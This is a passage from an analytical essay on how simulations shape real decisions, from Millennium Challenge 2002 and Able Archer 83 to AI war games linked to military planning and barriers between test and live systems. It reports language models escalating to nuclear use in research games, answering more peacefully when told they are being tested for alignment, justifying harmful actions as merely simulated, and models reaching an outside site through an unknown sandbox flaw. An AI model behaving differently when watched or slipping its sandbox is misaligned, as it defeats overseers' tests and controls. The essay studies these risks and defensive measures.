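Kernan refloated the virtual fleet for a practical reason. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to rehearse a real landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. Without the fleet, they would have had nothing to join, and much of the training would have been wasted. Zenko is sympathetic to this, and it is hard to see what else Kernan could have done with several thousand people on standby. Restarting a training exercise does no harm, provided that nobody later counts the second result as evidence that the ideas work.

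The restrictions on Red went much further than one restart. The organisers changed the rules for night operations twice in two days, and one version read "red forces will not initiate combat but blue may". From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff and had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue could not assemble enough troops to attack four islands, the umpires had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue could not find Red's commander with its own surveillance, so the umpires scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Blue also fired a type of missile interceptor whose first 50 were due in 2008. Even if those had arrived a year early, Blue would have fired 67 more than it had.

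Real systems caused some of the restrictions. The organisers had tied certain simulations to live equipment, so Red could launch ballistic missiles only in fixed periods and after giving notice. Van Riper also asked for terrorists in the game to shoot down a chartered aircraft carrying American forces. The umpires refused because they could not stop or change the program that was calculating Blue's deployment. It was running on a computer that was short of memory and that real operations were also using. Connecting a simulation to live systems can make it less realistic, because the players cannot do anything that would disturb those systems.

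Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days. In his report, he rated how much each restriction affected the experiment, from minor to very significant, and concluded that the "result was preordained" from 31 July at the latest. He gave six copies to senior officers and heard nothing back. The Pentagon kept the report secret until 2024, when it released a partly blacked-out copy to Jones, a journalist who had asked for it in 2013. Jones tells the story in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

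Joint Forces Command first dropped the doubts about its experiment in public statements. In 2002 its officials told reporters that the experiment had validated all 11 of its main ideas, and Kernan's deputy denied that anyone had rigged it. Yet the command's 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* concedes that the officers in charge had restricted Red's play until "the end state was scripted". The report's opening summary leaves out the scripting and describes a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the ideas so far. The public could not read any of the report for about a decade.

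It is unclear whether the game affected the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Jones found that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, asked Kernan what the military had learned that it "ought to apply to Iraq". This shows that Rumsfeld wanted to use lessons from the game, but not whether he did. Zenko points out that many players thought the scenario resembled an Iraq plan that Central Command was already developing, so any similarity between the game and the war could have come from that plan.

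The influence on Bell is better documented. He called the defeat a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 "red teams", groups assigned to think like the enemy. This evidence, too, is mostly his own recollection, though people are not usually eager to exaggerate a defeat.

The 2026 war with Iran only partly matched Van Riper's attack, which writers have also treated as a forecast of such a war. In CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026), James Jackson reports that US warships had destroyed almost all the Iranian cruise missiles, drones and small boats that attacked them. Yet in June Iran still had the Strait of Hormuz closed to normal shipping. Iran did not sink a carrier, but its cheap, scattered forces denied a stronger navy what it wanted, which is close to Van Riper's general point. The real ships' success does not show that the umpires were right to refloat the simulated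 fleet, because that fleet had the equipment planners expected by 2007 or somewhat later, not that of 2026.

### RYAN and Able Archer 83

A simulation can also influence people who take no part in it. In May 1981, the leaders of the Soviet Union and of its main intelligence service, the KGB, told senior officers to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They called the operation RYAN, from the Russian words for such an attack.

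The KGB also had a computer model for the same purpose. Business Insider describes it using a secret report completed in 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews US intelligence work. The model combined more than 40,000 weighted elements to compare Soviet and American strength. According to the board, the US score was fixed at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984, the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

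The score measured strength, but the Soviet leaders were worried about intentions. A weak harvest or a slow computer industry could lower the score without making anyone in Washington more inclined to attack. A low score was a sign of coming war only if the United States would strike once it was strong enough. That assumption was understandable, since the weights drew on what had mattered in the Second World War, which began for the Soviet Union with a surprise invasion, but no amount of data could have tested it.

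The reports from Soviet spies had a similar weakness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe themselves, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports left out these doubts and alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded with "a high level of Soviet military activity", including new deployments of strike forces, according to a US document quoted by the National Security Archive. US papers released in 2021 describe Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The activity ended on 11 November, when the exercise ended.

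Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 report (National Security Archive, 2015) supports those who think the danger was serious. In The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, an analyst who had studied 57 US intelligence documents writes that the world came close to nuclear war without Washington noticing. Other scholars think the Soviet leaders knew it was only an exercise. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the military measures were limited and that Moscow had good sources inside NATO. Some US analysts at the time thought the Soviets were "just huffing and puffing", in the words of another National Security Archive collection, perhaps to stop NATO from putting new missiles in Europe.

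The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, but it interviewed only Americans and Britons. Soviet papers have appeared since. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech by Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB who later led the country, and warnings at the level of the Politburo, the highest Soviet political body. It concludes that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike under cover of the exercises "to varying degrees". The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim. Some officials were afraid, and some units went on alert, but no published document shows the leadership preparing to order an attack that week. The role of the computer's score also remains unproven.

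The US response may have mattered more than the exercise. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level in response. The board thought he made the right choice, though he did not know how worried Soviet leaders were. If he had advised raising the alert level, the Soviet Union would have seen real American forces preparing to fight during an exercise it already suspected was a cover for war.

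### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perroots faced a situation in which one side's precautions can confirm the other's fears. Economists faced the same problem when they began publishing forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and so make itself wrong. They call a prediction "performative" if it affects what it predicts. Some performative predictions help to bring themselves about, as when people watch a video because a website recommended it. Others defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

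In the simplest case, the effect is proportional to the forecast:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Suppose a newspaper forecasts each day how many thousand drivers will queue for petrol the next day. Ten thousand would queue whatever the forecast, so a is 10. The number b is how many extra drivers queue for each driver forecast. The first forecast in the table is zero, and each later forecast is the previous day's queue.

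| Day | Forecast if b = 0.5 | Queue if b = 0.5 | Forecast if b = 1.2 | Queue if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

A forecast is correct if it equals the outcome it produces. Setting the two equal and solving gives:

correct forecast = a ÷ (1 − b)

With b at 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. Each day's forecast is half as far from 20 as the previous day's, so the newspaper's forecast is practically 20 within a couple of weeks. Half the drivers in that queue came because of the newspaper, but its readers would see only that the forecast was always right.

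With b at 1.2, the formula gives 10 ÷ (−0.2) = −50, which is useless because a queue can't have fewer than zero drivers. Each new forecast is 1.2 times as far from −50 as the last, so the queue grows every day. In general, repeated forecasts settle if b is between −1 and 1. If b is negative, they alternate between above and below the correct value, moving closer to it when b is above −1 and further away when b is below −1. At exactly −1, they alternate between the same two values forever, and at exactly 1, they rise by a every time.

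Real towns have a limited number of drivers. If this one has 100,000, the queue stops growing when all of them are in it, and a forecast of 100 is then correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if an outcome has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast would come true if published. This contradicts Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible, although the outcome that such a forecast predicts may be disastrous.

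When a government's response changes abruptly at a certain forecast level, there can be no correct forecast. Suppose a government mobilises its army whenever its analysts put the chance of an invasion at 50 per cent or more, and mobilising always deters the enemy. A high forecast then prevents the invasion and a low one allows it, so the analysts will look wrong whatever they publish. Someone who judges them only by whether the invasion came may dismiss them even though their warning prevented it.

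Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine learning, where companies use a program's predictions to make decisions and later retrain it on the results. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the program and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. For a single number and squared errors, their condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

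When retraining settles, the program is the best fit to the data it helps to create, so the bank has no reason to change it when new data arrive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A different program might have led to fewer defaults and smaller errors, but the bank would have to try it to find out. They also note that a forecaster can reduce its errors either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

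A military forecaster who expects an attack may unintentionally help cause it. Blue's ultimatum and approaching fleet persuaded Van Riper, who commanded Red, that war was certain, and he attacked. Blue was right to expect a fight, but that is weak evidence of what Red would have done if Blue had negotiated. The formula is only a rough guide to such cases because it assumes that people always respond to the same forecast in the same way. Governments learn, change leaders and sometimes ignore the forecast.

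### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors were using a strategy called portfolio insurance. It imitated a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price however far the market drops, and was meant to limit losses at a lower cost than a real option. A computer model calculated how many shares or share-index futures to sell as prices fell and how many to buy back as they rose. Investors usually chose futures because they were cheaper to trade.

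The calculation assumed that the investor could always sell at close to the current price. This was reasonable for one fund, but a former member of the presidential task force on the crash recalls, in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, that investors were protecting between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares this way. When prices fell, all of them had to sell at once to follow their models. Testing the strategy on past prices could not have revealed the problem, because hardly anyone was using it when those prices were set.

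The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) gave this selling much of the blame. Under their models, the insurers should have responded to the previous week's market fall of about 10 per cent with at least $12 billion of sales, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. Other traders could guess that the rest was coming, which gave them a reason to sell first. According to Financial History (2018), one insurer, Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, sold almost $1.1 billion of shares from General Motors' portfolio on Monday, in 13 blocks of two million shares.

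The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, disagreed. Its *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributed the start of the crash to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions and rejected the idea that technical trading strategies had set it off. The commission's data on large traders, as summarised in *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, put portfolio insurance at 12 to 24 per cent of the selling in the main index futures. The economist Richard Roll added strong evidence the same year. All 23 national stock markets he examined fell that October, and most of the others fell further than the American one, though few had much computer-driven trading.

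The formula from the petrol queue, a ÷ (1 − b), makes the disagreement clearer. Here a is the fall that bad news would have caused by itself, and b is the further fall that each percentage point of decline sets off through automatic selling. For the total fall to reach 22.6 per cent, b must have been about 0.78 if a was 5 per cent, or about 0.34 if a was 15 per cent. The commission's view implies a larger a and a smaller b than the task force's.

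Nobody can observe a and b separately, because the crash happened only once. The insurers' share of sales is not enough to separate them either, since it leaves out traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell. Roll's evidence makes it unlikely that portfolio insurance caused the worldwide fall, but it is less useful for explaining why so much of the American decline came in a single day. Hurried selling by insurers, and by traders trying to sell before them, is a more convincing explanation for that.

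## AI war games joined to military planning

In 1987, portfolio insurers sold almost directly on a computer's calculations. War games have usually been much further from action, because staff first had to turn the lessons into a plan. AI models can finish a game in minutes and start again with a different opening. If the same software also drafts military plans, a game may produce a plan that a commander only has to approve.

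Suppose a headquarters wants to keep a strait open to shipping. If software joined every step, the work would go like this:

1. Planners describe the scenario, including each side's forces and aims.
2. AI models play the two sides and choose their moves.
3. A simulation calculates the results, such as ships sunk and fuel used.
4. After many games, software ranks the plans by how well they did.
5. A commander chooses a plan.
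6. Staff or software turn the plan into orders for real ships.

No ship moves until the last step, but a mistake in any earlier step can distort the scores used to rank plans for the commander. One language model may do several of these steps. If it wrongly expects the enemy to back down after a warning shot, it will play an enemy that backs down and then recommend the plan with the warning shot. Asking another copy of the model to check the plan may not help much, because it would share the same weaknesses, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its AI chief executive did.

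### Thunderforge and the January 2026 strategy

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype planning system. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) lists Anduril and Microsoft as partners, and the military's Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. According to the unit's press release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), Thunderforge will use language models, "AI-driven simulations, and interactive agent-based wargaming" to improve how the military "prepares for and executes operations". MeriTalk reports that the contract announcement describes AI agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action".

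Three months later, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. There seems to be no public account of how Thunderforge performed.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out more ambitious plans in January 2026. Its AI strategy lists seven projects to start that fiscal year (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Another is Ender's Foundry, whose name recalls *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a real battle is passed off as training. This project is meant to speed up AI simulations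 and their "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops".

A "sim-ops" loop presumably means that data from operations update the simulation, whose results then shape operations. If both steps were automatic, the simulation would be a digital twin of a war, and a simulated enemy move could change what real units do. The loop could also be a faster version of what staffs have always done, with a person passing results between the simulation and operations. The strategy's wording fits either reading. Each project has one accountable leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). There seems to be no public account yet of Ender's Foundry in operation.

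Other parts of the chain already exist separately. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Air Force first used a system called WarMatrix to support GE 26, a two-week war game with more than 150 participants. Physics-based models and simulations informed the rulings on what happened in the game. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence software, is at the other end of the chain. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

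| Step | Publicly documented use | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI models play the sides | Research experiments | Thunderforge |
| Software calculates outcomes | GE 26, with human players | Faster simulations in Ender's Foundry |
| Software compares and improves plans | No detailed account | Thunderforge |
| A commander chooses | People decide | No published plan to change this |
| Software helps carry out the decision | Maven, for finding and selecting targets | Agent Network |

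No public document shows the output of an AI war game becoming military orders without a person in between.

### Reports of simulation in the Iran war

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) comes closest to describing an AI simulation in wartime. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Central Command declined to comment on the systems being used against Iran.

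Anthropic had confirmed part of this two days before the attack. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive listed "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning" among the military's uses of Claude (Amodei, 2026). He did not mention Iran, and "modeling and simulation" could cover a war game, a supply calculation or help with writing a simulator's code.

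Later accounts claimed more than the Journal did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited the Journal as reporting that the command had used Claude for these purposes "during the strikes". The Journal's sentence describes how the command generally uses Claude. It does not identify a scenario that Claude simulated or a decision that the result changed. A few days later, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model.

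The evidence about targeting is firmer. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and praised the contribution of xAI's model Grok. But software can pick out a launcher in a photograph without simulating a battle, so Stanley's statement does not confirm the Journal's report about simulations. Central Command probably used Claude to simulate battle scenarios at about the time the war began, but it is unknown whether those simulations influenced any strike.

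### Early experiments and Payne's nuclear crises

Much more is known about how language models play war games in research. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Each game began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. In all three scenarios the models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. They built up arms, and some suddenly turned to nuclear weapons, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

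The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 crises between two invented nuclear powers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, and the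 opponent was not told that it was unintended.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. One of those choices was a series of tactical strikes that the model had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

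GPT-5.2 seemed to win more often and escalate further when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. If deadlines made no difference, a gap in wins this wide would still arise by chance about one time in sixteen, because there were so few games. Payne also changed the story along with the deadline, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

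The rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory. The prompts also gave the models characters to play, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures. Payne replies that models given the same characters and rules behaved very differently. In one game, for example, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side used a nuclear weapon. This variation shows that the rules did not determine the result, but it leaves open what the models would do in a game that rewarded a settlement.

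A known ending can also cause conflict in a simpler game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that conflict broke out in every game when models knew the number of rounds was limited. Standard theory predicts this because nobody can punish a betrayal at the end, as with the cartels in Andon Labs' simulated year, and the fear of a last-round attack gives each side a reason to strike sooner.

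### How wording changes the recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models' advice more directly. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the contractor for Thunderforge. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising and how the danger was framed. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

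Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

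The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, although only the order of the options had changed.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2, which launched a nuclear attack in all 90 runs with English prompts. The model was advising an invented country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt said that the leadership "expects you to WIN". GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in the study by Jensen and colleagues, so neither study alone shows how the model behaves in general.

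Touchent also found that the language a model reasoned in could change its choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a side that was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt included an instruction to do all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Language made almost no difference for several models because they launched nearly every time.

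Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Planning software might also describe a request as an exercise, for ordinary reasons. A model could then answer when it would otherwise have refused, so the commander could miss a refusal they would have wanted to see.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can also make a model look more peaceful. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added "You are tested for alignment with human values", with every model's average falling. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of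 the models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties came first for 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as they did not clearly give more to civilian casualties.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that changing the format of a character description without changing its meaning could alter a game's outcome.

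### From a game to advice in a real crisis

These experiments may not show how a language model would advise planners in a real crisis. Human players may take risks in a game that they would be afraid to take in office, because nobody dies in the game. A language model has nothing to lose in either case, but its advice depends on the text it receives, and the text of a real crisis may well lead it to behave differently. In the hacking tests, models often justified harmful actions on the grounds that their surroundings were simulated. A game could therefore exaggerate how aggressive a model's real advice would be. But planners may give a model real data in the format of an exercise, and its advice could then be as aggressive as in the game.

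Models may also escalate because they were trained on stories in which crises get worse. Payne suggests a more specific source, the large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The behaviour is a concern under either explanation, because a model's advice in a real crisis would draw on the same texts.

Early escalation in war games is not unique to AI, which is a reason for caution about blaming the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in geopolitical simulations and found that the human players also escalated between the first and second rounds. Most models followed a similar path, though their choices resembled the humans' less in later rounds. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts is evidence that models can go further than people, but Payne's study and the one by Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so neither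 can show whether models escalate more than people do.

History is only a rough baseline for judging the 95 per cent rate of nuclear use in Payne's games. The rate looks unlike human behaviour because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne points out that there have been few severe nuclear crises, and that people can study only those that ended without nuclear use. His games also put the models in a crisis every time.

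The rates of escalation in these games are therefore poor estimates of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The instability of its recommendations is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on whether the model responds as if the danger were real. A headquarters that asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce a different recommendation.

### More plans, examined faster

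Military planners have good reasons to want these tools. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at the Defense Innovation Unit, said planning relies on "decades-old technology and methodologies", according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*. Large human games are rarely replayed. With AI players, a staff could run a game a thousand times, changing one doubtful assumption at a time, and a person would still choose the plan.

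Searching through more plans has a drawback, because the plan with the highest score is likely to be one that the simulator overrates. Engineers have the same problem when they train control policies in a simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real merits of possible plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the simulator's errors are independent and have the same spread. The table gives the average result of choosing the plan with the highest simulated score.

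| Plans compared | Simulated advantage over an average plan | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 26 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 35 points | 18 points |

The commander who compares 100 plans gets a much better one than the commander who compares three, so the planners are right about the benefit. But the simulation overstates the chosen plan's advantage by about 18 points with 100 plans, compared with 6 with three. That larger error could be dangerous if the commander is deciding whether to fight, rather than how. The problem is worse if the errors are not independent. A simulated enemy that always yields too easily would make every aggressive plan look better than it is, and running more games would not reveal the mistake.

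Running a game many times also makes rare recommendations more likely to appear. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proposing a nuclear strike in each game, 100 independent games will produce at least one such proposal 63 per cent of the time. Staff can study the proposal as a useful warning about the model or the scenario, but it is harmful if the software scores the strike as a success and ranks it near the top of the list.

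### Deference to machine advice

During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, gave the standard assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same video, quoted by DefenseScoop, he said AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. Critics doubt that the human decision remains a real check at that speed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the danger that people "may rely too much on the system".

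The number of reviewers matters because the war moved so quickly. One team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour. Officers had probably approved many of the first day's targets before the war, so these figures do not show that anyone rushed. Cooper's assurance could be true whether the reviews were careful or very quick.

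A war-game ranking is harder to check than a target. An officer can compare a target with a recent photograph, and in 1979 officers could compare NORAD's display with satellite data, but no sensor can show whether an enemy will surrender next month. The commander's best check is a separate analysis by people who have not seen the ranking, but that takes time the software was supposed to save.

The commander also chooses only from the plans on the list, and may not think to ask for a sixth when given five ranked plans and a few minutes to decide. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

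No published experiment seems to have measured how often commanders reject a bad plan that an AI war game has ranked first. One would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same plans, show the ranking to only one group, plant a serious flaw in the top plan and vary how long the officers have to decide. The worry that commanders will defer to the software is plausible, but neither it nor the claim that their judgement will catch its mistakes has been tested.

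Deference can also affect what leaders think a war is for. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that targeting systems are used mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By the end of the first month, strikes had hit 13,000 targets in Iran. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

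## Technical and procedural barriers between tests and live systems

A commander with a few minutes to read a ranked list of plans is a weak check on what happens next, so engineers try to add barriers that still work when people are hurried or mistaken. The barriers below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, starting with those that depend least on anyone's good behaviour.

### No connection, or a connection in one direction

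If no cable or radio link joins a test computer to a live one, a mistake in the test cannot reach the live system over a network, whatever the software does. NORAD chose this barrier after the false alarm of November 1979. It built an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs for about $16 million so engineers could run new warning software and simulated attacks without using the computers inside Cheyenne Mountain.

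The facility could not replace every test on live equipment. In March 1980, engineers were checking how a new radar and a satellite ground station reported to NORAD, which required a connection to the live system. Testing in a separate building also did not prevent ordinary breakdowns, such as the failed chip that June. And engineers eventually have to install the tested software on the live machines, along with any faults the tests missed.

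Outside testers can rarely isolate an AI model completely, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual arrangement, in which a sandbox confines the model's actions, such as running code it has written. At least the link between the sandbox and the model has to stay open.

A one-way data link, or "data diode", uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so nothing can travel back. A bank could use one to feed live prices to a trading program in shadow mode, and the program could not send orders back through it. But the link does not check whether the data are true, so if someone installed it pointing from a simulator to a warning centre, it would send the centre data about a simulated attack.

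### Credentials and outgoing connections

When a test system must be connected to a live one, it can have its own passwords and keys, which the live system rejects. This protects against accidents, such as an agent sending a deletion command to the wrong database. It fails when the agent can access a live credential, as at PocketOS.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks external testers to keep the key for the model's own service outside the sandbox too. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent never holds it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly, which limits the damage if a key leaks.

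With an allowlist, software at the edge of the test network blocks every outgoing request except those to a short list of permitted destinations. This is much safer than blocking a list of forbidden sites, because nobody can list every outside computer in advance.

A list of approved sites can still be too coarse. People use PyPI both to download software and to publish it, so a tester who approves the site without restricting the action allows both. The software enforcing the list can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a flaw that nobody had known about. The most common failure is probably that somebody believes the list is in force when it is not. Testers can check before each run by trying to reach an unapproved outside address from inside the sandbox and confirming that the attempt fails.

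### Names that nobody can own

In 1999, the internet's standards body set aside the endings .test, .example and .invalid so that nobody could ever register a website under them. It later reserved some numerical addresses for documentation, and North American telephone companies keep a block of 555 numbers for fiction. A test that uses only reserved names cannot reach a real company by coincidence.

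Testers often avoid reserved domain names such as acme.example because they look fake, which gives a model an obvious reason to think it is in an exercise. Irregular, which used a plausible invented name instead, now says testers have to recheck such names before every run, because a name that was free in January may belong to a business by June. Testers could also buy the domain themselves, so that any stray traffic would come to them. This keeps the test realistic for a small annual fee, but it doesn't stop an agent that goes looking for other targets.

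### Exercise labels and arming signals

Labels are weaker because they need someone to read them. In Hawaii, the officer missed the word "exercise", and in 2017 several websites dropped the marker from Nasdaq's test prices. A label works better when every test message carries it and the live system automatically rejects any message that has it. But a test that loses its label still looks real, and if a warning centre instead ignored every message without a "real" label, it could miss an actual attack.

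A prompt's description of a test environment is also a label and can be wrong. Anthropic now wants testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a technician leaves the connection open, the claim is false, but the instruction still applies.

Engineers can require a distinctive signal for actions such as detonating a nuclear weapon, where doing nothing is the safe default. Since the 1970s, designers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have put switches called "strong links" between a weapon's power sources and its detonators. A strong link closes only if it receives a particular sequence of 24 pulses of two types. The choice of sequence matters more than the number of possible sequences, which is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Damaged wiring tends to produce steady currents or regular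 repetition, so the designers chose a sequence with no simple pattern. In typical designs, a wrong pulse locks the switch.

A weapon normally has two strong links. One needs a signal that represents a human decision, and the other needs one produced by actual flight conditions, which a weapon in a burning aircraft would not experience. Other parts, called "weak links", are designed to fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. The signal sequence guards against accidents and need not be secret, because separate coded locks guard against unauthorised use.

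The scheme requires that equipment not store the whole sequence ready to send, so that no single fault can release it, and the same rule applies to ordinary software. Knight Capital's router lacked this protection, and one yes-or-no flag started a dangerous function. Some websites use a simple arming signal by making people type a project's name before deleting it. This helps stop a distracted person from deleting a project by mistake, but it hardly stops an AI agent, which can read the name on the page and copy it. For an agent, the signal would have to come from somewhere it cannot reach, such as a person's separate device.

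### Confirmation and stop switches

Independent confirmation usually comes too late to prevent the first response. In the false alarms of June 1980, bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, according to the National Security Archive. Commanders then called off further action because the sensor readings were normal.

Confirmation also takes time, and a faster plan can leave less of it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that in the late 1970s US planners weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was real by adopting the option of launching missiles while the attack was still on its way.

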